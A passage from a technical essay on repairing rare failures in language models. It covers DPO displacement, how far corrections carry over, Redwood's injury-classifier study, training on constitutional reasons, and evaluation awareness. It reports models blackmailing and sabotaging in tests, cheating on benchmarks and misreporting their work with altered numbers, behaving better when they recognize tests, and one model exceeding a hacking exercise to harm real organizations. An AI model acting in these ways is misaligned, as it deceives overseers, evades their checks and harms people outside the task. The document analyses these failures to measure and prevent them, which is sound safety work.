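Tokens that both answers share cause much of the entanglement. In a simplified model, the effects on shared tokens before the first difference cancel. Where the answers first differ, the preferred token becomes more likely and the rejected token less likely. Shared tokens after that point make the preferred answer less likely. A small experiment with GPT-2 was consistent with this. The preferred answer gained probability when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but lost probability when the same words followed in both. The loss was greater when the shared ending was longer.

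This seems to conflict with the "No" and "Never" result, where one-token answers were enough to cause displacement. But the simplified model behind Yuan and colleagues' one-token result keeps the internal states fixed, while Razin and colleagues let them change. "Positive" and "Negative" are also opposites, so the difference between their vectors is more likely to point in a useful direction.

For the pancake insult, the two answers in a good pair would give the same recipe and differ only at the end, where one stops politely and the other insults the cook. If the insult appears in the middle of the recipe, the developer can cut both answers shortly after it, so that they don't also differ in the rest of the recipe.

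### Limiting the damage

Pairing a failure with a good answer works best when the two differ in the behavior being trained. For example, a refusal paired with real compliance works much better than two refusals. Yuan and colleagues also suggest contrasting only the tokens that matter, or dividing each answer's gradient by its norm. To a first approximation, the division guarantees that the preferred answer doesn't lose probability and the rejected one doesn't gain any.

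Training against failures that the policy itself produces also causes less squeezing. In "Only idiots cook pancakes", three of the four tokens are already likely, and the pushes from gradient ascent add up to 1.6. A four-token insult from another source, with each token at a probability of one in 1,000, would receive a total push of nearly 4. Ren similarly argues that DPO works better on fresh samples because the rejected answers are less improbable.

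Ren's other remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. After DPO, the resulting model won 65% to 69% of comparisons against one given ordinary fine-tuning when ChatGPT was the judge, and 52% to 60% when Claude was. Using this remedy for rare harmful outputs would be a mistake, because the initial fine-tuning teaches the model to produce them. Ren warns about this and suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

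A *retention loss* preserves the rest of the model's behavior, either by training on good answers or by penalizing movement away from the original model. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, applying it to the preferred answer in each pair makes it easier to raise that answer's probability but harder to lower the rejected answer's. When the two answers share most of their text, it is probably safer to draw the retention examples from other prompts.

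The developer can also cap the push against the bad output. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, reports that DPO's own damping of this push is often too weak for rejected answers that are already very unlikely. A simple cap is to stop penalizing an output once its log-probability has fallen by 6.9, which makes it about a thousand times less likely. Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the good and bad answers, the developer should also track each answer's log-probability separately and pause training if the good answer's begins to fall.

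## Whether the repair reaches failures nobody collected

Every repair so far starts from failures that the developer has found or can at least describe, but users will run into others. Models generalize, so correcting known failures may prevent some of these too, but probably not reliably. If correcting rudeness about homework reliably removed the pancake insult, ordinary training on common failures would also fix the rare ones, and most of the work in the previous sections would be unnecessary.

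The reply is partly right, but a correction can carry over much more to some failures than to others, and those it doesn't reach remain.

### How far a correction spreads

Let $z_c$ be the logit of a common failure that the developer trains against, and $z_r$ the logit of a rare one that nobody collected. A small step against the common failure moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla z_c$, which also changes $z_r$ if the two depend on the same parameters. For each unit by which $z_c$ falls, $z_r$ falls by

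$$\kappa=\frac{\langle\nabla z_r,\nabla z_c\rangle}{\|\nabla z_c\|^2}$$

We can call $\kappa$ the carryover. The inner product is the same kind of coupling that caused trouble in the previous section, where it tied good answers to bad ones. Here the developer wants it to be large. If $\kappa$ stays roughly constant during training and both failure rates are low, then

$$\frac{p_r^{\text{after}}}{p_r^{\text{before}}}\approx\left(\frac{p_c^{\text{after}}}{p_c^{\text{before}}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

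Suppose training reduces rude answers about homework from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and the pancake insult starts at one in a million:

| Carryover | Pancake insult after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| −0.2 | 1 in 400,000 |

The case for relying on generalization is strongest when carryover is high. The training signal then comes from the homework answers, so the insult's rarity doesn't slow its decline at all. This benefit fades once rude homework answers also become rare, because the policy then produces few examples of either.

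The repair should carry over well to uncollected failures when they share an internal cause with the collected ones. For example, the model may become hostile whenever a user seems incompetent, whether the subject is algebra or baking. Training that weakens this tendency should reduce the hostility in every subject.

The repair should be unlikely to reach an uncollected failure that has a separate trigger. Correcting oven temperatures written in ordinary digits teaches the model little about temperatures written in Roman numerals. The repair should also be unlikely to reach a memorized exception. A model that has read a widely copied recipe ending with an insult may recite the whole text when a request closely matches the original wording, however polite it has become otherwise.

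Most sets of failures will have several causes. Suppose a model fails ten times per million rollouts. Nine of those failures share a cause with the ones the developer collected, and one has its own trigger. A repair that makes failures with the shared cause a thousand times rarer lowers the total only from 10 to about 1.009 per million. The developer's tests, built from the collected failures, show a thousandfold improvement, but users see only a tenfold one. Repeating the same repair would achieve almost nothing. So even strong evidence that models usually generalize gives developers little information about the failures left after training.

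### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research examined the failures that remained after several rounds of repair. They wanted a story generator that never described a character being injured. A language model proposed each next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

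They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled story excerpts. Then they attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that also got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

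Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so any improvement came from the kind of examples, not their number.

| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

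The random test couldn't detect any improvement, even with 100,033 excerpts. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large change could have gone unnoticed. Search time was a more sensitive measure, but it can double without failures becoming half as common.

Training on the earlier attacks also gave some protection against attacks made with the tool. But the examples that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well against its predecessors, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the beginning, and three rounds of training had not fixed them.

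Those failures at first looked milder. In small samples, the worst miss before the attacks described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst one afterwards only implied that someone's father was dead. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. Some of the apparent improvement reflected the contractors' habits. A developer who relies on one group of testers, or one attacker model, can overestimate improvement in the same way.

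This was a small classifier from 2022, and a current model would understand the stories much better. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to perform better, but not to change the situation fundamentally.

### Training on reasons

If carryover depends on a shared cause, training on the reasons for good behavior might work better than training on more examples of it. The best evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on near-copies of the blackmail and sabotage tests improved results on those tests but not on a broader audit. Anthropic had used such near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after Anthropic had broadened its methods.

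They then tried a dataset in which the AI faces no temptation. In each conversation, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior in the tests to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies did. The model trained on these conversations also did best on the broader audit.

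This is good evidence of carryover, because the training conversations had no tools and put the user, not the AI, in the dilemma. The effect depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution available. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below the 22% before training. Skipping a step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference from the full process that was within the margin of error. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the explanations caused the improvement.

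The researchers also trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well, instead of on demonstrations, and then gave it some ordinary chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

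Good behavior can also remain tied to a particular context. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

Training on reasons therefore looks like the best available way to increase carryover, but these experiments reduced failure rates from tens of percent to around 1%. They can't show whether the same training would make a one-in-a-million failure a thousand times rarer. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that although Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their tests, this doesn't guarantee good behavior in every situation.

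Other safety training has carried over less well. In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, Gemini's resistance to the strongest attack in ordinary language hardly extended to an unfamiliar tool. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report that attacks using a single technique succeeded against one open OpenAI model in one of seven categories of harm, while attacks combining techniques succeeded in five. The study used only 70 prompts, so its exact success rates mean little, but the result shows that protection against known attacks may not extend to combinations of them.

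### Learning the content of punished examples

Training against collected failures can have unwanted effects beyond those failures. Suppose an agent finds a bug in its developer's code and exploits it to earn a higher reward. The developer can't fix the bug, so they train the agent on this example with the lowest possible reward. To avoid the exploit reliably, the agent may have to store information about the bug. Another prompt could later elicit that information, or someone with access to the agent's token probabilities could infer it from which tokens are suspiciously unlikely.

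This happened in a contrived experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model first went through DPO training in which 2,560 random passwords appeared only as rejected answers. Further training then taught it to write 95% of these passwords after a special prefix. With that prefix, the model also gave the tokens of the other 5% about 13% more probability than chance, although it had never been rewarded for writing them. Each password had 16 tokens, so a complete one became about seven times as likely as a random guess, but its probability was still practically zero.

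The effect appeared only in some models, and only when training froze half of the network, so it is no reason to stop using negative examples. But removing passwords, personal details and working exploits from them, or replacing these with invented ones, takes little effort, and the model can learn to avoid the behavior just as well.

### Checking a repair

A developer can test how far a repair carries over as follows:

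1. Before training, sort the collected failures by type and set some whole types aside. For example, train on insults about the user's cooking and hold out sarcasm and insults about the user's family.
2. After training, build a new proposal model from the repaired policy and estimate the failure rate for each type, including those held out.
3. Repeat the measurement with reworded prompts, other languages, longer conversations and different tools.
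4. Measure refusals of harmless requests and the average quality of answers.
5. Look for the same behavior in a changed form.

Holding out random examples isn't enough to test whether the repair reaches failures nobody collected. If a developer paraphrases each failure ten times and then splits the collection at random, nearly every test example will have a paraphrase in the training set, so the test will mostly measure how well the model remembers its training examples.

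Comparing trained and held-out types gives an estimate of the carryover, $\kappa$. If the failure rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 for the trained types, and from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 for a held-out type, then $\kappa$ is $\ln 5/\ln 100$, or 0.35. It makes sense to repeat this with different types held out and pay most attention to the lowest value, because the types with the least carryover will make up most of the remaining failures. But the developer can only hold out types that someone has thought of or found.

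To measure average quality, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. People preferred the final filter's output 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but this barely affected quality because the generator could propose another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be of little use, so its developer also needs to measure how often it refuses them.

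The check for changed forms is the hardest to automate. When training makes an insult less likely, the squeezing effect described earlier moves that probability to other responses, which may include a backhanded compliment that the judge doesn't flag. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of opportunities to cheat, the model cheated in about 10% of rollouts on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In many of the rollouts that were still flagged, the model had described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code. This hid what the code did and at first made the flags look like mistakes by the automated graders.

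Fable 5.2 seemed to misreport its work about as often as Opus 5.5 did. So one form of cheating had become much rarer while a closely related form had not, which is consistent with low carryover. The post calls its results tentative, and they don't show what in the model's training caused the difference.

The held-out types also must not influence later decisions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations can then badly mislead them. Evaluations can mislead even if the developer never trains on a held-out example. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs, none of which affects the held-out failures, and each test finds ten failures on average. The best of the 20 will typically show only four or five by luck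 alone. If the developer picks that model, the repair will seem to have halved the failure rate. A final test on types that played no part in the choice would correct the error.

### Models that recognize tests

These checks assume that a model behaves in tests as it does with users. Suppose that a model would fail at rate $p$ in real use, but that in a share $r$ of those cases it recognizes a test and behaves well. The measured rate is then

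$$(1-r)\,p$$

If $r$ is 40%, the test underestimates the failure rate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other errors in measuring rare failures. If $r$ is 99%, the true rate is a hundred times the measured one. The size of this error depends on how often the model recognizes a test in the situations where it would otherwise fail. Those situations may be the easiest to recognize as tests, since an opportunity to commit blackmail looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does.

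Models are increasingly recognizing when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. To measure this, an investigator examined the model's internal state with interpretability tools, and a judge scored the evidence. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct the measured failure rates. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within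 a few months.

Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can greatly change its behavior. In one obvious trap, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of rollouts. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its rate about fivefold.

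But tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain the drop for Fable 5.2, because the added line stated what the benchmark measured. The error depends on what the model believes the test is for, so no standard correction will work for every test.

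A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

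A developer therefore shouldn't discard a failure because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence. Good behavior on a test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. A developer who has just repaired a model faces the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and context-dependent misbehavior may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

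A model could also withhold a behavior during training, which would leave the behavior uncorrected.

Developers can reduce these problems by building tests from real conversations and comparing the results with actual use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly. Measuring failures in actual use depends on monitors that can detect them, usually other language models that read an agent's actions and reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.
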